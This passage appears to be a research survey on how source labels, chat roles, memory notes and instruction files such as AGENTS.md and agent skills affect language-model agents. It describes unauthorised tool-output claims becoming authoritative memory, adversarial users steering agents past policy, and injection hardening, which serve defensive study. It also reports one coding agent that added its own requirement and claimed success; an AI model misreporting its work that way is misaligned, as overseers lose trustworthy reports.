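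On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted a wrong "previous solution". Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the step-by-step reasoning the problems require. But the problems are also easy for a model of this strength, so it may have been too confident in its own answer to adopt another, consistent with the earlier finding that confident models follow contradicting contexts less.

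They also put one label inside another. Adoption in this run was 82.6% with "Reference:" alone, 28.2% with "Reference:" inside an "Example:" frame, and 26.2% with "Example:" inside a "Reference:" frame. They conclude that the outer label limits the inner one, and that the effect is more than a reaction to a keyword. But the word "Example" lowered adoption to almost the same rate in both positions, which a keyword effect would also explain.

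Every planted statement was wrong, so a label that suppressed it always looked beneficial. The experiment can't show whether "Example:" would also make a model ignore a correct fact.

### A user's claim against a document's

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) recorded how 27 models answered everyday questions and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K without help. They then added a statement attributed to the user, one attributed to a document, or both. They tested both correct and wrong statements.

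They estimated how many times higher the odds of a right answer were when a source gave the correct answer than when that source gave none. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, the figure was 7.88 for a user and 10.53 for a document. The user's influence relative to the document's was therefore

7.88 / 10.53 ≈ 0.75.

This ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, so a document usually had more influence. The ratio averaged 0.895, which is a mild preference, and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55.

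The ratio covers only correct statements. To see how models handled wrong ones, Li and colleagues looked at questions the models had answered correctly on their own. Models kept their answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correction from a user 87% of the time and from a document 90%. Attributing a claim to a document therefore made models more likely to accept it, especially when the claim was wrong.

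Much of this preference seems to come from post-training. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it, which reversed a preference for users. In Qwen3, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

The preference nearly disappeared when statements that put the answer into a fixed template were replaced with claims that GPT-4o wrote to refer to the details of the question. The content of each claim was the same for the user and the document. The ratio rose from 0.85 with the template to 0.97 with the claims on the everyday questions, and from 0.84 to 0.99 on the mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that natural, relevant text is more persuasive and hides the cue about its source. The models also relied less on their own knowledge when given these claims, which fits that explanation.

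Training on a mixture of correct and wrong statements made models more resistant to wrong statements but less likely to accept correct ones. When a wrong statement contradicted its correct answer, Qwen3-8B kept the answer 67% of the time, up from 18%, but its acceptance of correct statements fell from 92% to 65%. When the user and the document disagreed, its accuracy rose from 59.9% to 73.7%.

### Notes that lose the record of who authorised them

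A label can also disappear before a model needs it. An agent that works over many sessions can't keep every conversation in its context, so many systems have a model condense the history into short notes. A note that reads "The user's home city is Asterhaven" doesn't show whether the information came from the user or a tool result. The claim may be true in both cases, but an agent that updates the user's profile needs to know that the user authorised the change.

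Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, distinguish three labels for what a note may be used for:

- *Authorized*: the note can support a fact about the user, a preference, a decision or an instruction.
- *Attested*: a trusted source asserted the content, but this doesn't establish what the user wants.
- *Unendorsed*: the agent may keep the note as background, but can't base a protected action on it without the user's approval.

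The labels express permission, not truth. In the experiment, the source alone determines the label. User text is Authorized, assistant text is Attested, and tool output is Unendorsed. This rule is cruder than the definitions, which would allow a trusted calendar tool to attest that a time slot is free.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations. In one pair, the user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the authorised history, the user adds "My home city is Asterhaven." In the other, the user doesn't mention a city, and the tool result includes a third party's report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. The rest of the conversation is the same.

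A later request depends on the city but doesn't name it, so the agent has to find it in its notes. The benchmark requires a tool call with "Asterhaven" after the first history and prohibits the same call after the second. Other pairs test whether the agent treats an assistant's suggestion as a user's decision, or a procedure in an outside document as a standing rule.

The researchers tested seven note-writing prompts, five of them adapted from widely used memory systems, with seven models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model judged the notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim became a note with more authority than its source allowed. The notes from the remaining combination left out all 350 unauthorised claims.

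On average, the models omitted 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their source, and upgraded 17.8%. They therefore dropped the limits on about two-thirds of the claims they kept. A low upgrade rate can be misleading when a model omits most claims. GPT-5.5 upgraded only 5.2% of unauthorised claims, but that was nearly half of the 11.2% it kept.

Zhan and colleagues then marked the claim and told the models to store it, which raised the share of upgraded claims to 55.8%. The share fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, although the models kept about as many claims as before. This added instruction removed more than four-fifths of the upgrades, so the instructions for writing notes matter a great deal. Zhan and colleagues still attribute the main weakness to the models, because some upgrades remained. One of the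 seven original prompts had told the model not to add information about provenance.

### From the note to the action

To test the effect on later actions, Zhan and colleagues gave the models the notes directly. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| What the model received | Took the prohibited action | Took the required action |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
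| The same, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source, plus an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two rates in the first row had to be about equal because the note and the request were identical in both cases. The row shows how often models act on a bare note. The warning made them act on the note less often in both cases, but did not make them more selective.

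Stating the source in words, as in "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven", lowered prohibited actions by only 10 points, while the formal label "Unendorsed" lowered them by more than 44. One likely reason is that the sentence gives the origin and leaves the model to work out what is permitted, whereas the label gives the permission status directly. Even so, GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases when it had the label without the source.

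Finally, they ran the whole process from conversation to action, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the notes and acting on them. Another model identified the message behind each note, and the role of that message determined the label. The agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them, while required actions went from 139 to 140. The 350 pairs come from only 50 conversations, so the true error rate with labels could still be as high as about 7% if we count each conversation as one independent case. The notes also omitted authorised facts in 94 of the 350 authorised histories, and the labels couldn't restore them.

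### When system and user instructions conflict

Chat roles are the most common labels in a context. Developers put their instructions in the system message and usually expect them to override the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using harmless formatting conflicts. For example, the system message asks for at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts and ran each combination twice, swapping which rule was in the system message and which was in the user's, for 1,200 cases.

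When given a single rule, the six models followed it 75–91% of the time. When two rules conflicted, GPT-4o followed only the system's rule in 47.0% of the simply worded cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20.3% and Qwen2.5-7B in 10.1%. Some of the remaining replies satisfied neither rule, as a 150-word reply would if one rule required "at least 300 words" and the other "less than 50 words".

The content of a rule also affected whether models followed it. When both conflicting rules were in the user's message, all six models more often used lower case than capitals and more often wrote more sentences than fewer. A system message requiring lower case may therefore seem authoritative when the model would have tended to use lower case anyway.

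Stating the priority in words worked better than relying on the message role. Geng and colleagues labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which should win. GPT-4o followed the right rule 71.4% of the time when this guidance was in the system message and 75.1% when it was in the user message. For Qwen, the figures were 38.7% and 53.7%. All six models followed the right rule more often when the guidance was in the user message.

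Newer models do much better on a related test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations with system rules that the user's request would break. The format rules in the table cover things like the language of the reply or a word to avoid. The last two columns cover all kinds of rules, first stated plainly and then worded more firmly, for example with an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

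| Model | Format rules | All rules, plain wording | All rules, firmer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| GLM 5 | 82.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.6% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 62.0% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Geng and colleagues. A model can satisfy many of the newer rules by refusing the user's request, while a refusal in the earlier test would usually satisfy neither rule. The format column also mixes plain and firm wordings. Still, the plain-wording results show that some 2026 models almost always follow the system message, and that a newer release date doesn't guarantee this.

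Firmer wording helped weak models most, but adding text didn't always help. When the system message also prescribed a refusal and the scoring required it, average compliance fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell to 41.1%. Compliance also varied by rule. Across all wordings, models kept to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time.

### Separating role, label and position

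A system message normally comes first, so when a model follows a user's conflicting rule instead, the cause could be the user role or the later position. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors in 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as two ways to capitalise a field name. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its chat role and a label such as "Operator policy for this deployment."

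They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with and without reasoning. The first three rows below count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions, and each range covers all models in a family.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First instruction wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
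| System instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Real system message compared with the same labelled text in a user message, in tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

The first two rows show that a simple rule such as "the last instruction wins" would be unreliable. Every model usually followed the first of two instructions within one message, but models often followed the later one when the instructions were in separate messages.

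The third row shows a large difference between model families. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above user messages, which may explain why they favour the system instruction. But their chat format also differs from Qwen's, and there are only two gpt-oss models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. The smaller gpt-oss model often took no action. It followed the system instruction 62.94% of the time in the table, which excludes those replies, but only 34.57% of the time when they are counted.

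In the last row, the same policy prevailed less often in the system role than as labelled text in a user message. This may not be due to the role itself, because these chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message (the developer message in gpt-oss), so moving the policy changes its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, none of the models showed the loss, and in gpt-oss the real role helped by 11 to 14 points.

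Position and role can reinforce each other. When Laddha and colleagues sent the policy last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a developer message, compared with 54–63% if it was labelled user text. Moving the system message to the end made Qwen 3 follow it 20 to 48 percentage points more often, though the model still followed it in a majority of conflicts in only three of ten settings.

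When instructions don't conflict, neither the system role nor the user role has a consistent advantage. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with the same 160 rules in either the system message or the user message. Putting the rules in the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 in Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash and 1.8 in Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5.

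In some of the models that ignored the system message, stating a priority explicitly worked better than relying on the message's role. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and stated that the lower number takes priority, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed this rule in 98.51% of the replies that chose an instruction. It had followed the system instruction, sent first, in only 34.67% of conflicts. The 98.51% figure fell to 87.08% when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures. Users would seldom learn of the conflict from the reply, because at most 2.92% of replies that chose between two instructions showed signs of mentioning it or hedging.

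A label is therefore most likely to change a model's behaviour when it determines whether the text applies or what it permits, as "Example:" and "Unendorsed" do, or when the model was trained to rank that role. The wording of a factual claim can matter more than its label if the claim reads like a natural part of the context. When instructions conflict, a forecast of which one the model will follow will often be wrong if it considers only their roles and not their order, whether they appear in the same message, and how that model was trained.

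## Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent uses a program (the harness) that lets a language model search and edit files and run commands. Many developers now write standing instructions for these agents and store them in the repository that holds a project's code and its history. The most common format is AGENTS.md, a text file at the top level of the repository. The file usually describes the project's layout, gives the commands for building and testing the code, and lists conventions to follow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar file named CLAUDE.md.

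The harness puts this file in the context at the start of a session, so it is present at every step whether or not the task needs it. An agent skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts, templates and reference documents. It enters the context in stages, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. At first, the context contains only the skill's name and description. If the agent selects the skill as relevant, the harness loads the text of the main file, and the agent opens the other files as it needs them.

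These files consist largely of instructions, so they are useful for testing whether a model that follows its input also benefits from it. The log shows whether the agent ran the commands the file recommends, and tests show whether its code works.

### Success rates with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent-model pairs on two sets of Python tasks. The first set, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks based on real issues in 11 popular projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the researchers compared runs without a file to runs with one that the agent had generated using its recommended setup command.

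Popular projects are not typical of most code, so the researchers built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. This let them add a third condition, in which the agent was given the developers' own file. The agent had one attempt at each task in each condition, and solved the task if its code passed all the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

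| Model (agent) | SWE-bench Lite: no file | SWE-bench Lite: generated file | New tasks: no file | New tasks: generated file | New tasks: developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini (Codex) | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder (Qwen Code) | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

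On average, generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these changes is statistically significant, but the files may still have had an effect. Based on p = 0.21, the results for the developers' files are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, which many teams would find worthwhile.

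The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the only significant result among four comparisons and would not remain significant after correcting for all four.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that instruction files "generally reduce task success rates". In the revised version, which this section follows, they found no significant change in either direction.

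### Obedience and its cost

Generated files increased the cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and both increases were significant. Agents also took an average of 2.45 more steps on SWE-bench Lite and 3.92 more on the new tasks. A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file.

The developers' files added 3.34 steps. The paper reports that they increased cost by "at most 19%", but its cost table shows a 42% increase for GPT-5.2, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. The 19% is the average of the four models' increases.

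Gloaguen and colleagues examined the agents' logs to find out what the extra steps were. Agents with an instruction file in the context ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files. They also used the tools the files recommended. They ran uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The figures for repository-specific tools were 2.5 and less than 0.05.

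These ratios exaggerate the effect of the file, because a file that mentions uv usually belongs to a project that uses uv, and an agent might have learned that from the code. In a cleaner comparison, between runs on the same tasks with and without a file, agents still used repository-specific tools more often when they had a file.

The models also reasoned for longer. On the new tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote 14% more reasoning tokens with a generated file and 20% more with the developers' file. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the additional instructions make a task harder.

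Repository overviews, which makers of coding agents recommend including, did not help agents find the relevant files faster. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had a dedicated overview, as did nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated. No agent took meaningfully fewer steps to reach a file that the real fix had changed, and GPT-5.1 Mini took significantly more. Its logs show that it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

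The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files but solved about as many tasks as before, where "solved" means only that the code passed the tests. A developer who writes a file to make agents use uv or follow a naming convention may get what they wanted, but the success rate would not reflect it.

### Files that repeat the documentation

Success rates may have stayed flat partly because agents could find the same information elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with every agent except Claude Code, which they left out to save money. After the agents had generated their instruction files, the researchers deleted the rest of the documentation, including example code. Without that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

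The paper gives no p-value for this gain, but the result fits the earlier experiments on missing information, in which a passage made little difference if the model could get the same fact elsewhere. It also means an instruction file could help more in a poorly documented project than these averages suggest.

Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing instructions cut the cost of running it by 21% on the new tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Its success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7% on the new tasks and from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant. The testing instructions therefore clearly affected how the agent worked, but had no detectable effect on whether it succeeded.

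When the researchers grouped the new tasks by the length of the instruction file, they found no clear relation between length and either success or cost. These results don't suggest that an over-full file distracts the model in the way that irrelevant sentences did in the experiments on attention heads. The files also differed in other ways, though, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect. The extra cost seems to come mainly from the work of following the instructions, rather than from the number of words.

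All the tasks were in Python, which is common in training data. Models may already know its usual tools and conventions, leaving an instruction file little to add. Tasks in a less common language would better test whether such files can supply missing knowledge.

### Shorter runs and unchanged pass rates

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these findings about cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project accepted) from 10 repositories, with and without the AGENTS.md file. With the file, median run time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and median output tokens fell by 16.6%.

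They inspected the output for 50 tasks and found real attempts at the change, which rules out crashes and empty answers, but they did not measure whether the code was correct. Their result is therefore compatible with flat success rates. The two experiments' efficiency results do conflict, and the choice of agent doesn't easily explain why, since both ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2.

The tasks differed more. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, whereas the real changes behind Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks averaged 119 lines and reached 1,973. Lulla and colleagues also kept only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They suggest that such files save the agent from exploring the repository, but the finding that overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner counts against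 this.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested this question with 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked with no context file, with the whole AGENTS.md file in the prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could open when needed.

| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Pages on demand |
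|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 45 passed | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex | 30 of 51 passed | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

These rates are flat, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculates that it would detect a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks an agent either always passed or always failed, so a file had few chances to change the outcome.

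Khatri also looked at failures where the code missed only a few tests. In one, the task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed. The project's AGENTS.md file contained no fact that would have corrected this. Khatri concludes that agents fail these tasks because they lack skill, not knowledge of the repository. This is plausible for the four failures described, but four is a small basis for a general explanation.

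The clearest effect of a file was on how Claude Code tested its work in opshin, a compiler project. The project's instruction file contains a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the page on demand. Average run time fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it and 2,032 with the page on demand. The finding comes from five tasks in one repository, and Khatri looked for it only after seeing the data.

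It does suggest how instruction files could lower costs in one experiment and raise them in another. An agent will do more work if it obeys an instruction to test thoroughly, and less if it obeys a warning about slow tests. If so, whether costs rise or fall depends on what the instructions ask for, and would not be predictable from the presence of a file alone.

Khatri proposes two other explanations. One is that the reported savings reflect the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, but a longer prompt would not by itself make a run shorter. The other is that the earlier experiments used agents from different companies, and that different tasks are difficult for different agents. This explanation relies on Khatri's mistaken description of Gloaguen and colleagues' work as a study of Claude. Three of their four models were not Claude models.

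Agents can still react differently to the same file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of rules and checked their final code with hidden tests. The file lowered the pass rate by an average of 7.7 points (interval 2.6 to 13.4), but this average describes none of the four agents well. The pass rates of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode each changed by less than 2.5 points, and nearly all the loss came from a fourth agent, whose pass rate fell by a third. That agent had added a requirement of its own and reported success.

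### The same skill in one file or several

With skills, researchers can test organisation separately from content. Style guides recommend a short main file with links to the details, so that the agent reads only what it needs. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared this layout with a single long file. An agent first rewrote each skill as one self-contained file, then split that file into a short main file and linked supporting files. The researchers used automated checks, a second model and human reviewers to check for missing or changed content.

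GPT-5.4, running in Codex, attempted 82 tasks five times under each condition, which gives 410 trials per condition.

| Condition | Trials passed | Pass rate | Skill files touched per trial | Uses of skill content per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 119 | 29.0% | – | – |
| One file | 172 | 42.0% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Linked files | 189 | 46.1% | 3.85 | 3.92 |

Chen and colleagues counted a "use" when the agent read a file or ran a script from the skill and then visibly applied the result, for example by correcting its code. They had a language model judge which events qualified and did not check its judgements against human labels.

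They present the threefold rise in both counts as evidence that organisation changes behaviour. Part of the rise is automatic, because when one long file is split into four, an agent has to touch four files instead of one to read the same text. The count of uses has the same weakness, since a single reading of the long file could inform several later actions.

The timing of the reads is better evidence. With one file, 8.5% of the steps that involved the skill came in the last third of a run, compared with 15.5% with linked files. Agents seem to have gone back to the supporting files while checking and repairing their work.

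Linked files had 17 more passes, a gain of 4.1 points, but the margin of error was 6.0 points, so the effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. Linked files did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44.

Some of the tasks show why more reading doesn't always help. In a task on reproducing code from a research paper, a linked page led the agent to a test it could run and learn from, and passes rose from zero to five out of five. In a task on finding a planet's orbital period, the agent read and applied three linked pages, yet passes fell from five to three. One failed run gave a period of 2.80 when the correct answer was 5.36. In a video-indexing task, passes fell from five to two as the agent spent its time repairing paths to helper scripts and waiting for slow transcriptions. With five trials per version, a change from five to three could easily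 be chance.

Chen and colleagues recommend linked files for exploratory work such as code repair, and single files for tasks with strict numerical or formatting requirements. They derived this advice from the same 82 tasks, so it needs testing on new tasks.

Having a skill mattered much more than its layout. Both versions raised the pass rate by at least 13 points over no skill, whereas AGENTS.md files barely changed success rates. This is probably because the benchmark supplies skills chosen for its tasks, which may contain procedures the model doesn't know, while an AGENTS.md file describes a repository the agent can already read.

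When a task comes with several skills, a plan for combining them may also help. Cheng and colleagues kept the skills fixed and varied only the instructions for using them. In all three setups they tested, giving goals for each stage of the work or a map of which outputs depend on which led to better results than giving only the order in which to use the skills. The map outperformed stage goals mainly on tasks with five or six skills, and there were only 11 of those tasks.

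### Failures caused by relevant skills

A skill can also make an agent fail. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none. It collects 125 cases in which a run with a skill failed while a comparison run passed. In another 182 cases, both runs passed, but the skill increased both token use and running time, and more than doubled at least one of them.

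The skill was unsuitable for the task in only two of the 125 failures. In 86, the skill was on topic, but the agent implemented part of the task wrongly or left it out. One task was to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent computed (exports − imports) / GDP without multiplying by 100, so its values were a hundred times too small. Another task required several settings to be adjustable, including the choice of language model. The skill's example showed how to adjust the other settings but not the language model, and the agent copied the example without adding the missing setting.

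In the second case, a sound input clearly misled the agent. The example was accurate but incomplete for this task, and the agent gave it more weight than the task's own list of requirements. Dong and colleagues advise authors to mark which parts of a skill are requirements and which are only examples or defaults.

The researchers selected cases that had failed, so their sample can't show how often skills cause failures. The comparison is also weaker than the title suggests, because in 87 of the 125 failures the passing run used another skill. That skill may have helped, while the one in the failing run may have done no harm. Each outcome also comes from a single run, and agents sometimes fail by chance. The researchers read the logs to exclude doubtful cases, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

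Of the 182 expensive runs, 114 involved unnecessary work, most often repeated testing and checking (67 cases). The length of the skill's text was the main cause of the expense in only 46 runs. This agrees with the results for AGENTS.md files, where instructions on testing raised costs without measurably improving success.

A skill's relevance is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Cheng and colleagues compared the pass rates of three models in each of three harnesses, with and without the same skills. On 36.78% of the 87 tasks, the skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some of these reversals will be due to chance, since each task had nine comparisons, but agents also struggled in the logs to carry out the skills' recommended procedures.

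In a second test, they ranked published skills by how well they matched the task. In 23.19% of cases, a lower-ranked skill did better than the first choice. Ranking the same skills by whether they supported the specific operations a task required raised the first choice's pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 points. The test had only 23 tasks, so this gain amounts to about one more task solved.

### Coverage and similarity of generated files

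A checklist of contents might predict whether an instruction file will help, even if the file's presence and relevance don't. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) derived a template from 3,387 instruction files in 1,000 repositories. It has 16 categories, such as build commands, code style, security and contacts. They based it on what developers include and tend to add over time, rather than on what makes agents succeed.

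They then had language models generate instruction files for 62 cases where a developer's file already existed. Structural coverage is the share of the 16 categories that appear in a generated file. When GPT-4o-mini received the template, the coverage of its files rose from 18.7% to 82.8%. The template names those same categories, so this is close to a test of whether the model can follow a list of headings.

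They measured how closely the content of each generated file resembled that of the developer's. ROUGE-1 measures shared words, and embedding similarity compares numerical representations of meaning. All four methods in the table used the template.

| Method | Structural coverage | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 82.8% | 0.423 | 0.681 |
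| GPT-4o-mini with three retrieved examples | 78.6% | 0.459 | 0.683 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 64.5% | 0.304 | 0.373 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned on developers' files | 16.6% | 0.273 | 0.608 |

The methods rank differently depending on the measure. GPT-4o-mini had the best coverage without examples, but its output shared more words with the developers' files when it was given examples. Fine-tuning cut CodeLlama's coverage by about three quarters but raised its embedding similarity by more than half.

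Files written by developers don't typically have high coverage. The 62 reference files contain an average of about nine of the 16 categories (556 in total), or 56% coverage. GPT-4o-mini's files score higher on this measure. All the files it wrote without examples had a section on ownership and contacts, although the model was given only basic facts about the repository and a short summary, which are unlikely to identify the right people.

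Shanto and colleagues also compared 278 generated sections with the originals by hand. Only 19.4% kept everything the developer had asked for, 61.2% kept part of it, and the rest were missing. For example, a section on the project's structure might describe the general layout but leave out a specific rule for navigating it. Such a section counts fully towards coverage and can score well on similarity.

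A generated file could also get a perfect similarity score despite containing the wrong command, because the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite both that file and the original in general terms before scoring them. An instruction to run a particular test command, for example, became an instruction to run the project's tests. This makes files from different projects comparable, but it removes the exact commands and paths that an agent would need.

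Two complete files for the same project can also disagree. In Dawarich, an application for recording location history, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from repositories with several instruction files and found different guidance in 16.1%. Some of these differences are legitimate, because the files may apply to different parts of a project. When they apply to the same code, agents following different files could undo each other's formatting.

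No coding agent used the generated files, so neither coverage nor similarity has been shown to predict an agent's success. Similarity to a developer's file is also a doubtful target, because developers' files produced no significant gain in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. A direct test would give the same agent the files from all four methods, on the same tasks, and count how many it solved with each.

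## A quality score for an agent's context

Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, scored contexts and also ran agents on them, whereas the study behind the instruction-file template scored files without giving them to a coding agent. He concludes that the quality of an agent's context predicts the agent's behaviour, and that each aspect of quality predicts a matching aspect of behaviour.

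### Seven criteria and three contexts

The study covers three kinds of agent, for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. Each worked with three contexts of increasing quality:

- The *poor* context has a vague role, weak or missing tool descriptions, few supporting documents and almost no rules about what to refuse.
- The *structured* context adds a clear role, precise tool descriptions, documents from the field and better organisation.
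- The *hardened* context also adds refusal conditions, rules for escalating a case, a separation between trusted instructions and untrusted text, and a requirement to confirm risky actions.

ProofAgent Harness, an open-source testing program, scores each context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. By default, the overall score is the unweighted average of those seven scores.

| Criterion | What it covers | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
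|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role clarity | Explicit role, scope and goals | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Guardrail coverage | Refusals, escalation, restricted actions | 2.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Instruction consistency | No conflicts between rules, or a stated order of priority | 4.0 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Tool schema quality | Clear names, argument types, side effects and advice on when to call each tool | 4.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
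| Grounding sufficiency | Enough evidence for the claims the agent has to make | 5.8 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Injection hardening | Trusted instructions kept apart from untrusted text | 3.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Token efficiency | Little redundant text | 5.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The scores come from "jurors", which are language models prompted to judge from different points of view. An earlier paper on the program, *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), describes a rigorous juror, a lenient one and a contrarian one that looks for hidden weaknesses. The program normally takes the median of their scores. If the jurors disagree strongly, it can show them each other's reasoning and have them score again.

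To test behaviour, the program simulates a hostile user for 25 turns. It may, for example, get the agent to make a harmless-sounding concession and later treat that as permission to bypass a policy. Jurors read the whole transcript and score the agent on safety, task success and other measures. Bousetouane ran 300 evaluations, 100 per field. The agents used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but each agent kept the same model while its context changed.

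| Average result | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Hallucination resistance | 3.21 | 5.61 | 5.40 |
| Tool use | 3.46 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| Critical failures per evaluation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

Every measure improved when the context went from poor to structured. Because the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that something in the structured context affected the scores, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

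### The correlations

Bousetouane used Pearson's r to link particular criteria to particular behaviours. Pearson's r ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square is the share of one quantity's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

| Context criterion | Behaviour | r | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding sufficiency | Hallucination resistance | 0.63 | 40% |
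| Guardrail coverage | Manipulation resistance | 0.60 | 36% |
| Instruction consistency | Instruction following | 0.57 | 32% |
| Injection hardening | Safety | 0.48 | 23% |
| Tool schema quality | Tool use | 0.47 | 22% |
| Guardrail coverage | Safety | 0.44 | 19% |
| Role clarity | Task success | 0.40 | 16% |

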